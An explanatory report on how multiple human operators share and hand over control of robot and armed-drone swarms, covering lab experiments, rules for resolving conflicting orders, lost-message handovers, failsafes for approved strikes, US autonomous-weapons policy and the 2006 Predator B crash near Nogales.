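Experiments have found only small differences between operators who share robots and those who divide them. Researchers in Pittsburgh asked pairs of operators to search a simulated disaster site for victims with 24 robots. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs who had 12 robots each with pairs who shared all 24 "call center" style. Those with their own robots searched a slightly larger area but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) added a version in which the robots planned their own routes. This improved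 results, but the effects of how the pairs divided the robots were "equivocal".

Patel and colleagues later cited work by Lee and colleagues as evidence that operators do better when each has their own robots, because operators who share a pool may give the same robot conflicting goals. The Pittsburgh researchers summarize their own work more cautiously.

How a pair uses a shared pool of robots may matter more than whether it has one. In their 2010 paper *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at the 30 pairs who had shared a pool. The 15 pairs whose robots planned their own routes found 15.9 victims on average, while the 15 who had to set the routes themselves found 12.3. Nobody told the pairs how to organise themselves. Eleven controlled all 24 robots jointly, 12 split the robots between them, and seven did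 something in between.

The joint pairs found more victims than the pairs who split the robots, and *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (2010), by Lee, Chien and colleagues, also reported results favouring pairs who shared authority. But much of this advantage may come from the route planning, which eight of the 11 joint pairs had, compared with three of the 12 split pairs. Going by the averages, this difference alone would put the joint pairs ahead by about 1.7 victims.

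A second analysis, which accounted for route planning, still showed a difference between the ways of organising in victims found per area searched (p = 0.04). But the pairs had chosen their own way of working, and people who work well together may be more inclined to share.

The pairs who set routes by hand also left many robots unused. On average, more than seven robots got directions only once, and about four never got any. With two people responsible for all 24 robots, each could assume that the other would deal with a robot that was standing still. Wang and colleagues expected a pool to have a bigger advantage if the robots could report that they needed help.

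With automatic routes, the robots kept moving, and more victims passed through a camera's view without anyone marking them. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that automatic route planning improved results but might weaken operators' awareness of the situation.

Gao and colleagues used a similar search task with 48 people in 24 pairs, most of them strangers. In half the pairs, each person had 12 simulated robots. The other half shared all 24, but neither person could take over a robot that their partner was already controlling. The pairs that shared robots reported less workload and talked more, while those with separate robots spent more time driving them by hand.

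The researchers then built a computer model of the teams. It fitted the experiment much better once it included "backup", in which one operator helps an overloaded partner or corrects a mistake. Pairs with a pool could do this more easily. In the model, talking made a correction more likely but left less time for the robots. The researchers cite earlier research in which backup did harm when the work was already evenly spread, because people neglected their own tasks to help. They do not recommend a pool as a general rule.

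### From laboratory robots to armed drones

The imbalance between fixed jobs probably carries over to drones, because it came from how the work was divided and had little to do with the robots having wheels. The results about talking are less certain to carry over. Most participants had never met and had 5 to 30 minutes of practice with the system. A trained crew already has a plan and a shared vocabulary, and Patel and colleagues expect experienced operators to talk less and benefit more from the screen.

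The search experiments of 2009 to 2014 are also dated because their participants spent much of their effort watching video for victims. Software can now mark possible targets, as it did in the Salisbury Plain trial, leaving operators more time to check them. A new comparison of pools and subgroups could have a different result, and it would also have to count how often operators wrongly accepted what the software had marked.

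These experiments are also limited because they all used pairs of operators. The number of working relationships to keep up rises from one in a pair to 15 in a group of six. The Sheffield system has run with up to six operators and 144 robots, but only in simulation and with simulated operators, so those runs did not include the misunderstandings and annoyance that can arise between people.

An unattended wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a drone uses up its battery while it waits in the air, so neglecting part of a pool would do more harm with drones than it did in Pittsburgh. Borrowed drones would arrive faster than robots moving at eight centimetres per second, but they might have too little battery left to be useful.

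Nobody was jamming the links or shooting at the robots. The Sheffield chain is a single line, and each new robot joins roughly half a metre from its neighbour. If an enemy destroyed a robot in the middle, its neighbours would be about a metre apart, beyond their 80-centimetre range, and the two operators would lose contact until the robots closed the gap. Armed drones would need more than one path for their messages.

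Operators who made mistakes in these games lost a few points or some time. They had no reason to hesitate before acting on a partner's word, and no one had to approve a strike. A crew sharing armed drones would have to stop and check more often. A pool saves time by letting either operator answer, but that saving could disappear while both wait for the same commander's approval.

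## What happens when two operators give conflicting orders?

In the hypothetical mission, station A hands 12 of its drones to station B mid-flight. Suppose that during the handover, A orders them home while B orders them to keep watching a road. Both operators are authorised, and each believes they control the drones.

The drones can't follow two conflicting orders at once, so their software needs a rule for handling them. The drones might obey the latest order, or only one named controller, or a senior operator might have the right to override the others. Alternatively, each operator might control separate functions, or the software might blend the two orders or make the drones wait until the operators agree. Each rule fails in some situations, and in some conflicts they all fail.

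### The last order wins

Under a last-command-wins rule, a drone obeys the most recent order it received, whoever sent it. The tablets in the experiments by Patel and colleagues applied this rule to single robots, teams of robots, and the objects the robots moved. The rule needs no ranks or permissions, and an operator can correct a partner's mistake at once.

An operator can also interrupt a partner's work by accident. If one operator calls a robot away from a team that the other is using to push an object, the rest of the team pauses until that robot reaches its new position. The researchers didn't report how often orders clashed, so it's hard to tell how much trouble the rule caused.

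Having each drone obey the last order it receives would cause more trouble in the invented mission. A orders the subgroup home and B orders it to keep watching, within a second of each other. Some drones receive the orders directly and others through relays, so the orders don't reach every drone in the same sequence. Seven drones receive A's order last and fly home, while five receive B's last and keep watching, a split that neither operator wanted. If the drones confirm every order they receive, each operator gets 12 confirmations and may not notice the problem until the drones move apart.

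When two stations transmit separately to 12 drones, each drone may receive the orders in a different sequence, which could split the swarm. The laboratory robots described by Patel and colleagues could not have split for this reason. Their tablets sent every command to a central computer, which then instructed the robots, so the whole group received the commands in the same order.

### Numbering the orders and naming a controller

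A time stamp on each order would keep the 12 drones together, since they would all compare the same two times. NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard for communication between control stations and drones, recommends time stamps but doesn't require them. Messages without a time stamp are ordered by when they arrive, which is how the subgroup split. The standard's message header also has an unused field for a sequence number.

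Time stamps depend on accurate clocks. If B gives its order half a second after A, but A's clock is a second fast, A's order looks newer. All 12 drones in the subgroup then stay together but go home on A's order, when they should have obeyed B's.

Numbering the orders avoids the problem with clocks, but only if both stations share one count. Suppose a single computer numbers A's order 108 and B's 109. Every drone that receives both obeys 109, even if 108 arrives last. But both stations now need a link to that computer, and an enemy may jam it. The drones also obey the higher number even when the other order is better.

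Naming one operator as the current controller settles whose order counts. Each period of control could have its own number, say 6 for A's and 7 for B's, and every order would carry the number of its sender's period. Once the drones know that period 7 has begun, they reject A's order even if it arrives last, and all 12 keep watching. They should also tell A that they rejected it. A drone that has not learned of period 7 would obey A, so lost messages could still divide the subgroup.

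*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) tests HORUS, a system that lets only one operator control each robot at a time. Operators wear headsets that show a miniature map with the robots on it. To use a robot, an operator needs its lease, a temporary grant of control. Free robots appear white, the operator's own green and a partner's red, and the controls for red robots don't work. All operators have equal priority. The first to claim a robot keeps it while using it, and someone else can take it when they stop.

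In the test, 18 pairs searched simulated buildings with three wheeled robots, and the leases prevented conflicting control of the same robot throughout. The study didn't test a version without leases, so it can't show how many conflicts they prevented.

It's also hard for software to judge whether someone is using a robot. In HORUS, an open control panel counts as use, so an operator who opens a panel and gets distracted can block a partner. An operator who closes the panel to study the whole map might lose the robot to a partner while planning its next move.

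A drone that changes controllers also keeps doing what it was doing, unless the software changes its orders. *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two rivals capture each other's simulated robots. A captured robot immediately adopts the last command that its new player sent. Under this rule, the 12 drones would start watching the road as soon as they passed to B. But if B had last ordered other drones to land, the 12 would land too.

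### Who may override whom

Under NATO's standard, a drone that already has a controller rejects control requests from a second station unless that station commands an override. The override applies to the function the station requests, so a commander could take control of the camera while someone else flies the drone.

A force needs some way to take control of the swarm from an operator who has not released it. The controlling station may be on fire, or its operator may be flying the drones toward friendly troops. A rule that only the current controller can give up control would fail in both cases.

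The standard leaves the concept of operations to its users, presumably including who may override whom. If operators A and B may each override the other, each can keep taking the drones back. This is still last-command-wins, but the operators are now competing for control of the drones instead of over single orders.

Ranking the stations would resolve conflicting orders, but the highest-ranking operator may have the worst information. A commander might see a drone leave its route and order it back, not knowing that another operator was steering it around a helicopter.

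The operator who loses control also has to find out immediately. The standard lets a station listen to the replies that drones send to other stations, so that it can tell who controls what, but doesn't require it to. An operator whose station doesn't listen might keep sending orders without knowing why the drone ignores them.

An enemy who can imitate an authorised station could use an override to steal the drones. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) found that current military command systems, including the Portuguese Army's, cannot manage secure control of commercial drones, particularly when control passes between ground stations. Adding an override to such a system would be risky.

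### Separate functions

Two operators can't give contradictory orders about the same function if they control different functions. NATO's standard separates control of the aircraft from control of its payload, and different stations can control different payloads on one drone. It groups weapons with payloads, so one station can control a weapon while another flies the aircraft.

If A controlled the flying and B the cameras, B could not keep the 12 drones over the road. A's order would send them home, and B would lose the camera view of the road. The software would not detect a conflict, but B would still have good reason to object.

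Functions can overlap in less obvious ways. The standard lists a flight mode called "Slave to Sensor", in which the aircraft, judging by the name, follows its sensor. The camera operator would then steer the aircraft, perhaps without realising it. A route can also include payload actions at certain points, so the person planning it may move a camera that someone else is using.

### Leaders that pull a swarm in two directions

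Some swarms take human orders through lead robots, as the Sheffield swarm did. Research on these swarms helps explain how drones might weigh competing influences, but in the main experiments a single operator steered all the leaders.

*Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways robots can follow a leader, called flooding and consensus. With flooding, a robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already done so. With consensus, it matches the average of all the neighbours it can sense, so the leader's influence is blended with theirs instead of taking priority.

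Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, compared flooding and consensus in simulations and with human operators. Flooding was significantly better at moving the swarm between goals, and in simulation the robots agreed on a direction much faster with it. Consensus kept the swarm better connected. When people were in control, sensing errors hurt both methods equally.

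That last result may not hold with several leaders. In *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), operators steered a changing set of leaders, and sensing errors affected flooding more than consensus. Operators reached far fewer goals when some robots were two steps from the nearest leader instead of one, but a third or fourth step made no significant difference.

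Two leaders with opposite orders would probably split a swarm under either method. Suppose five drones fly in a line, and the leaders at the two ends head in opposite directions at 10 metres per second. With flooding, each drone in between copies whichever leader's influence reaches it first, and one gap opens at 20 metres per second. If each follower instead takes the average velocity of the drones on either side, the middle drone ends up stationary and the four gaps each open at 5 metres per second, so the swarm still breaks up, but more slowly.

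Blending can also produce something that nobody ordered. In the invented mission, suppose that seven drones start home at 12 metres per second while five hover over the road. If all 12 can sense each other and keep averaging, they will all end up flying home at 7 metres per second, arriving late and leaving the road unwatched. Averaging can be more dangerous when one operator steers left around a tower and the other steers right, because the averaged command sends the drones straight into it.

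*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* also warns that influencing a group through more than one leader risks splitting it. It presents evidence that "stakeholders", robots that both influence their neighbours and respond to them, can sometimes keep their influence better than leaders. Two operators who each steered a stakeholder might therefore keep a swarm together longer, but neither would fully control it.

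A swarm can also split without conflicting orders. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes people using a robot to herd a swarm, which broke into smaller groups when its members were only weakly attracted to each other. An operator who sees drones leaving may therefore not be able to tell whether they are obeying another operator.

A single operator can manage with little information from the swarm. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), people navigated just as well when the swarm sent back less information. With two operators, the missing information might include which half of the swarm is following the other person.

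The Sheffield experiments avoided conflicting orders by having each robot follow only one of the two leaders. That seems safer for armed drones, since an operator can at least know which drones will obey.

### Waiting for the humans to agree

Drones that receive contradictory orders could hold their position until the operators resolve the conflict. No well-documented swarm appears to use this rule, though it is clearly appealing when one of the orders would be hard to undo.

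A multicopter can hold position by hovering, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. NATO's standard provides for circles, racetracks and figures of eight as well as hovering. However the drones hold, waiting three minutes for operators to settle a disagreement uses a tenth of a 30-minute flight.

Waiting also favors B, because the 12 drones are already over the road and B gets nearly everything B asked for if they stay there. If A ordered them home because a missile battery had spotted them, all 12 could be lost while they wait. An enemy able to send one false order could also freeze the swarm. The rule would therefore need a time limit and an agreed action for when the limit runs out, such as obeying the current controller.

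### When the orders fit but the plans don't

Patel and colleagues distinguish between operators who want the same robot and operators who set incompatible goals. Software can detect competing claims on a robot by comparing the operators' orders, but those orders may not reveal that their goals are incompatible.

For example, B sends 12 drones to watch a village quietly, counting on the nearby air-defence radar staying off. A sends the other 12 past the same village as decoys, to make the enemy switch that radar on. Every order is valid, no drone has two controllers, and none of the routes cross, but A's plan gets B's drones shot down.

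*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) proposes treating an operator's input as a request, which software checks against safety limits before the drone acts. This check could stop a drone from flying into the ground or another drone, but it wouldn't catch the conflict between the two operators, because both of their routes past the village would meet the safety limits.

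Leases wouldn't catch it either, because they show who controls a robot but not what that person plans to do. The test of HORUS suggests these are separate problems. Adekoya and colleagues had each pair work once in the same room, around a shared map, and once in separate rooms. When asked how clear it was who controlled a robot, participants gave ratings of 5.3 out of 7 in the same room and 4.7 in separate rooms, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.115). Their ratings for understanding a partner's intentions fell from 5.7 to 4.3, which is much less likely to be chance (p < 0.001).

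The researchers credit the shared map for the difference, but the pairs could talk only when they were in the same room, so talking may explain much of it. The pairs found about four of the ten targets either way. The incompatible plans in the village example would have lost them more than a few targets.

Operators could attach a purpose, an area and an end time to each order, such as "watch this village until 14:20, radar must stay off". Software could then flag an order to use decoys as a conflict. But people leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them, so the operators would still need to discuss their plans before the flight and whenever either plan changes.

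### Should anyone be able to stop an attack?

The rules described so far treat all orders alike. A force could instead let any authorised operator stop an attack, but accept an order to attack only from the current controller, with approval from whoever holds engagement authority. A mistaken strike is much more serious than a mistaken stop, because the controller can usually order an attack again, but nobody can undo a strike.

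The case for accepting a stop order from any operator is strongest during a handover. Suppose the 12 drones have passed to B, and A's sensor operator, who still receives video from one of them, sees children beside the target. If the drones obey only their current controller, they reject A's order to stop, and A has to call B and hope that B answers in time.

Unequal rules would also remove one cause of the seven-and-five split. If a stop always beats an attack order that is already in force, it doesn't matter which arrives last. Every drone that receives both orders stops. (A drone that never receives the stop still attacks.)

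One objection to letting any operator stop an attack is that stopping can kill people too. The drones may be protecting soldiers under fire, and an operator who sees only part of the situation may stop them for a bad reason. The risk grows with the number of people who can stop an attack. If six operators each wrongly stopped 2% of sound attacks, independently, about 11% of sound attacks would be stopped. An enemy who captured any one of the six stations could stop every attack.

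The word "stop" is also dangerously vague. It could mean holding fire, turning away, going home or ending the flight, and NATO's standard has a separate command for ending the flight. A drone that turns away in its last seconds may carry its explosives into a house next to the target. The order that everyone can give should therefore mean only that the drone must not release its weapon or begin its final dive, and must move to a holding area agreed before the mission. B would keep control of the flight. Planners would have to decide in advance whether a drone already in its dive can still break off safely.

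Someone also has to be able to lift the stop. A's warning achieves little if B can lift it by repeating the attack order, but if only A can lift it, an attack on station A could leave the swarm unable to strike. A reasonable compromise is to require a new approval from the holder of engagement authority, who first has to see who stopped the attack and why. The new attack order would carry the number of the stop it lifts, so that a late copy of the old order couldn't restart the strike.

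For planned strikes, where a delay of a minute or two rarely matters, the unequal rule with these limits seems better than obeying only the current controller. The rule is harder to defend for drones that intercept incoming missiles, because a mistaken stop may be as irreversible as a mistaken attack. There seem to be no published tests of the rule with armed swarms, so nobody knows how often operators would use it well.

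## What happens when an order or the handover itself is lost?

Rules for choosing between two orders help only if both orders arrive. Suppose station A sends station B a message to take over 12 drones and gets no reply. Either B never got the message, or B took control and its reply was lost. The drones may then have two controllers if A keeps giving orders, or none if it stops. A can ask again, but even if B's answer arrives, B has no confirmation that A received it.

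### Why no exchange of messages is enough

Computer scientists call this the Two Generals problem. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analysed it through a story about two divisions of an army, camped on two hills above an enemy-held valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

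General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a reply. But B knows that A is waiting for the reply, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived. A then has to acknowledge the reply, B has to acknowledge that acknowledgement, and so on without end. Even if the messenger gets through every time, neither general can be sure enough to attack.

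The proof starts by supposing that some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. Since the generals always act together, the receiver must also attack either way. The exchange would therefore work without the last message. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until none are left. But with no messages, B never hears of the attack, so no exchange can guarantee that both generals attack.

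A handover from operator A to operator B should either happen completely, with A giving up control and B taking it, or not happen at all. If A gives up control but B does not take it, the drones have no controller. If B takes control but A does not give it up, each operator may believe that they alone are in control, a fault known as split brain.

Designers can't rule out both having no controller and having two, but they can choose which error is more likely. Suppose each message has an independent 5% chance of being lost. If A lets go and then sends B a single message to take over, there is a 5% chance that nobody is in control. Alternatively, B could take over on receiving A's offer, and A could let go only on hearing that B has done so. The drones then always have a controller, but there is a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) that they have two. If the stations add a third message, so that B accepts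 the offer but takes over only when A reports letting go, there is about a 4.5% chance that nobody is in control.

Each extra step replaces one error with the other and barely lowers the risk. Repeating the final message lowers it more. If A sends its single message three times, the chance that B receives none of the copies falls from 5% to 1 in 8,000, but no number of repeats can bring it to zero.

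Two crews can avoid this problem by agreeing before take-off that control passes at 14:00. They then need matching clocks but no messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals, by contrast, start with no plan of attack. They need common knowledge of one, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, messages over an unreliable link can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them. For the same reason, the crews can't safely cancel their plan over such a link. The plan also doesn't help if station A burns down at 13:40.

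### How often an order misses a drone

An order to a swarm has to reach every drone. If each of 12 drones misses a broadcast 5% of the time, all 12 receive it only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). With 24 drones, this falls to 29%.

Repeating the order helps a lot. A drone misses three broadcasts in a row with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so all 12 drones get at least one copy about 99.9% of the time. The operator is less well informed, because the drones' acknowledgements can go missing too. If each drone acknowledges every copy it receives, and the link also loses 5% of acknowledgements, the chances are:

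| Times sent | All 12 drones have the order | The operator has heard from all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 2 | 97% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If a drone still hasn't acknowledged an order after three broadcasts, there is about an 87% chance that it received the order and only its acknowledgements were lost. If the order was to change altitude, the operator can send it again and carry on. If the order involved weapons, the operator has to assume the worse case, that the drone is attacking, whether the unacknowledged order was to attack or to stop.

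These figures depend heavily on the losses being independent. Besides lost packets, Patel and colleagues list limited bandwidth and distance as causes of missing information, and neither of these goes away within a second. Suppose each drone spends 5% of its time out of contact behind a hill, a minute at a time. Three broadcasts within one second are then hardly better than one, and the chance of reaching all 12 drones stays near 54%. Spreading the repeats over several minutes would help, but some orders are too urgent for that.

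### Repeating an order safely

A drone that receives three copies of the order "fly 100 metres north" must fly only 100 metres. Each order therefore needs its own number so that the drone can recognise copies. In Aslanidis, Koutsoubelias and Lalis's *Transparent Handover of Automated Drone Missions between Edge-based Control Stations*, the drone's software carries out each numbered request only once. If a copy arrives, the software resends the earlier result, which also replaces the first reply if it was lost.

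Drones can also report who controls them without being asked. The development dialect of MAVLink, an open message format for small drones, includes a draft message that each drone would broadcast about once a second and whenever control changes. The message would give the number of the station in control, or zero if there is none, and show whether another station may take over. A station that missed one report would get the next about a second later.

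Each of the 12 drones sends its own report, so B could see that seven have accepted the handover and five still report that A is in control. But every report is slightly old by the time it arrives, and a station that receives no report from a drone can't tell whether that drone has accepted. The format's developers mark the message as work in progress and advise against using it in production.

### Leases and control numbers

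If drones obey only station A until it releases control, and an attack destroys A, the drones will wait forever, and repeating messages won't help. A lease avoids this by giving a station control for a limited time, which expires unless the station keeps renewing it.

Suppose each drone holds a 10-second lease for operator A, and A's last renewal arrives at 14:00:00. A second later, A loses the link. Operator B asks for control at 14:00:03, and the drones reject the request. At 14:00:10 the lease runs out, and the drones accept B's next request. If A's link then comes back, the drones reject A's orders.

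The old station is now shut out, but the drones can be without a commander for up to 10 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in that time. If A disappears, the drones have to wait for the lease to expire. In a planned handover, A can end the lease at once, and the drones have to wait only if A's message is lost.

Station A's operator also has to know when A has lost control of a drone. Station A can run its own countdown, starting from when it sent the last renewal the drone acknowledged. The drone's countdown starts slightly later, when the renewal arrives. If both clocks run at the same speed, A's countdown ends first, so its operator knows that A has lost control before B can take over. This prevents split brain over that drone, but leaves a gap in which neither station controls it.

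A shorter lease shortens the gap but causes more false alarms. If A renews a three-second lease every second, three lost renewals in a row end it. If each renewal independently had a 5% chance of being lost, this would happen about five times an hour across 12 drones. A 10-second lease would almost never end because of such random losses, but losing the signal behind a hill for a minute would end either lease.

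Numbering each period of control, with 6 for A's and 7 for B's, also helps when messages go missing. A drone that missed the handover announcement detects the change when it first receives an order marked 7, either directly from B or through a neighbour. From then on, it rejects anything marked 6, including an old attack order that arrives late through a relay. Before it receives an order marked 7, it keeps obeying A for as long as A renews the lease.

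### Letting the drones vote

Leases and numbers don't settle who takes over. If A disappears and stations B and C both claim number 7, seven drones might accept B while five accept C. The drones can prevent this by electing a controller:

1. Each station that wants control asks all 12 drones for their votes under the next number.
2. A drone whose lease to A has run out votes for the first station that asks, and votes only once for each number.
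3. A station that collects at least seven votes takes control, and the other drones obey it too.
4. If no station gets seven, each waits for a random time and tries again with a higher number.

B and C can't both win, because any two groups of seven out of 12 drones share at least two drones, which would have had to vote twice. Lost votes can't produce two winners either, but they can leave the swarm without a controller until the next attempt.

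The mission's planners still have to decide beforehand which stations the drones may elect. The drones' vote determines who sends their orders, but it doesn't give anyone engagement authority.

Attack drones make elections harder because they destroy themselves when they strike. After five of the 12 have struck, a station needs the votes of all seven that remain. After a sixth strike, no station can win. The drones could remove each lost drone from the list of voters while they still have a majority to approve the change. A station would then need six votes when 11 drones remain and five when nine remain.

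That works if the drones are lost one at a time. If six disappear at once, the other six can't tell whether the missing drones are wrecked or out of contact. If they remove the missing drones from the list anyway, and those drones are only behind a hill, the missing six might do the same, and each half could elect its own controller.

### Passing on what the old station knew

A new controller also needs to know what the old one ordered. Copied logs can provide this if stations record every order and reply and share the logs before anyone needs them.

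Aslanidis and colleagues built a system for a single drone controlled by a program that can run at any of several stations. The drone picks one station, for example the closest, as its master and rejects requests from the others. The master numbers and records each request and the drone's reply, and sends the log around a ring of stations. The other stations run the same program using the recorded replies instead of contacting the drone, so they keep up with the mission. When the drone picks a new master, the old master sends the new one the rest of the log, and the program continues from there.

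A laboratory test of the handover used two laptops as stations and a small computer to run the drone's software. A simulated autopilot flew past 25 points, 50 metres apart. The handover took almost no time when the log was nearly empty and about 0.9 seconds when it held two megabytes. Sending the log more often kept the delay down without noticeably slowing the mission.

The system isn't made for stations that suddenly disappear, however. A new master starts only after it receives the log from the old one. If an attack destroyed the old master before it sent the log, the new one would apparently never start, and the drone would already be rejecting everyone else. The method also requires a program that always makes the same decision from the same information, while two human operators with the same log may well disagree.

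Consensus protocols, which keep copies of a database in agreement when computers fail, handle the loss of a station by combining logs with elections. In the invented mission, an order would count only after at least seven of the 12 drones had stored it. Any station that later wins an election also needs seven votes, so at least two of its voters have the order and can pass it on. This would preserve a strike approval, its time limit and any cancellation even if station A burned down.

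This delays orders, because A has to hear from seven drones before an order takes effect. The delay may be acceptable for approving a strike but not for stopping one, so it makes more sense for each drone to obey a stop order as soon as it arrives and store it with the others afterwards.

### When the swarm splits into parts

Suppose a ridge splits a swarm of twelve drones, with seven on B's side and five on A's. The seven are a majority, so they can elect B. The five can't elect anyone, and A has to give up control once it loses contact with a majority, even though its station still works and receives video from all five. If the swarm splits into three groups of four, nobody can take control of any of them.

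Planners could instead let each part of the swarm have its own controller. This seems better for watching roads, since the worst likely result is two cameras on one road. It is more dangerous for strikes, because both parts might attack the same truck, or one part might attack a house that the other's operator has just recognised as a school.

One compromise is to let the smaller part fly and observe under A but not start any new attacks. Another is to tie each strike approval to a named drone. If the commander approves an attack by drone 4, only the part with drone 4 can carry it out, so one approval can't lead to two strikes. But if drone 4 crashes, the attack has to wait until someone can reach the commander for a new approval.

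When the separated parts of the swarm regain contact, the drones can compare control numbers and follow the station with the highest. Merging the logs is harder because their orders may conflict. If A sent two drones to guard a bridge while B declared the bridge a target, someone has to choose between the plans.

### What drones do when nobody is in control

A drone without a controller falls back on its failsafe, which someone chose before the flight. The usual choices have different consequences for a strike that the commander has already approved:

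| Failsafe | Main risk | The approved strike |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Nobody can correct a mistake | Goes ahead, even if an operator is trying to stop it |
| Hold position | The battery runs down in view of the enemy | Waits, and may become outdated |
| Return home | Home may be the station that the enemy has just hit | Doesn't happen, unless someone turns the drone around |
| Land | The enemy may capture the drone | Doesn't happen, but a loaded weapon is left on the ground |
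| Accept a new controller | The new operator may not know the plan | Depends on whether the approval survives the handover |

A drone can use several of these in turn, but the timing has to fit the lease. If a drone goes home after five seconds of silence and its lease runs for 10, it will leave before B can take over. A better sequence might be to hold after a few seconds, accept a new controller after 10 seconds, go home after a minute or two and land if the battery won't last. The drones also need separate heights or departure times, since all 12 might turn for home at once. If only five lose contact and leave, the other seven may carry on with an attack meant for 12.

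When the link is down, continuing an approved strike is the hardest choice to defend, because silence may mean either that nobody objects or that an objection can't get through. If the approval itself were a lease, the drone would attack only while it kept receiving renewals, so losing the link would stop the strike.

But low-flying drones often lose contact behind trees and buildings just before they reach the target, so this rule would cancel many justified attacks. Planners could set a point after which the drone no longer needs renewals, as long as the target is still at the approved location. For an ammunition depot in an empty field, that point could come several minutes before impact. For a truck on a village road, it should come as late as the link allows, because people can walk into the road after the last picture arrives.

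In the invented mission, the commander approved the strike, so it may still stand when station A is lost and control passes to station B. But B's operator may not have seen the target, and A's operator may have tried to withdraw the drones just before the link failed. The drones should therefore suspend the strike until B has the log and the commander confirms the approval. If B's operator can't reach the commander or a deputy, the strike should lapse.

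### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, had a separate rule for lost communications in its 2012 version. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons are supposed to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the rule required a design that would not select and attack new targets by itself when communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has no separate rule for lost communications.

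The 2023 text has a more general rule that a weapon must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it must stop if it can't finish within the limits, but the rule doesn't require it to stop just because the link failed.

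For example, suppose the commander approves a strike on a particular truck, but only inside a marked area and before 14:20, and the link fails at 14:10. The drone may still attack at 14:15. If the truck leaves the area, the drone has to break off.

Dropping the old sentence probably changed less than it seems to. The Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, and this applies with or without a link. The directive also lists degraded communications as a cause of failure, and designers must make failures less likely and less harmful. But it no longer requires them to design specifically for degraded communications, and it states that reducing failures doesn't mean never attacking. Fully autonomous weapons, which the old sentence didn't cover, may select targets without an operator, subject to the directive's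 limits and, in most cases, approval by senior officials.

A second deletion affects who can take control of a drone. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and that the new version omits that phrase. An official told the group that the change was for technical accuracy. The directive still requires protection against interference by unauthorised people, but it has no rule for a handover between two authorised stations, or for what happens to an approved strike when one of them disappears.

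The text may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Shorter testing would be especially risky for handovers, because the worst failures may occur only when several messages are lost in a particular order, which a brief trial could easily miss.

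On 23 September, after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the existing directive as current. No revised version appears to have come out by early December.

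## How have handovers failed in practice?

A handover can also fail when every message arrives. On 25 April 2006, a border-patrol drone over Arizona accepted a transfer of control exactly as designed, and its engine failed within seconds. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) describes the resulting inquiry as the first by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) into the crash of an unmanned aircraft. The inquiry's published documents give an unusually detailed account of a failed handover.

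### The crash near Nogales

The aircraft was a Predator B, a turboprop drone with a 20-metre wingspan. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned it, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The control station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle to lock the iris. Before control passed to the camera console, someone had to push its lever forward to keep fuel flowing to the engine.

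NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the flight. Take-off was nearly two hours late because the first console couldn't connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem. Several pilots then took turns at the controls. The accident pilot began a second turn at 03:00, after a briefing the pilot described as normal.

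Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the first console went blank. When it came back, the data from the aircraft had frozen. The pilot decided to move to the second console, and the agent left the station. The checklist for this switch had five items: turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and match three sets of controls, starting with the fuel lever, to those on the old console. The pilot was in a hurry and didn't consult the checklist, but remembered checking the first two items.

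The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. CBP's procedures assigned the second seat to the avionics technician, who was in the room but didn't sit there.

Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57, and a warning of engine failure appeared four seconds later. About two minutes remained before the station lost all data from the aircraft, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine.

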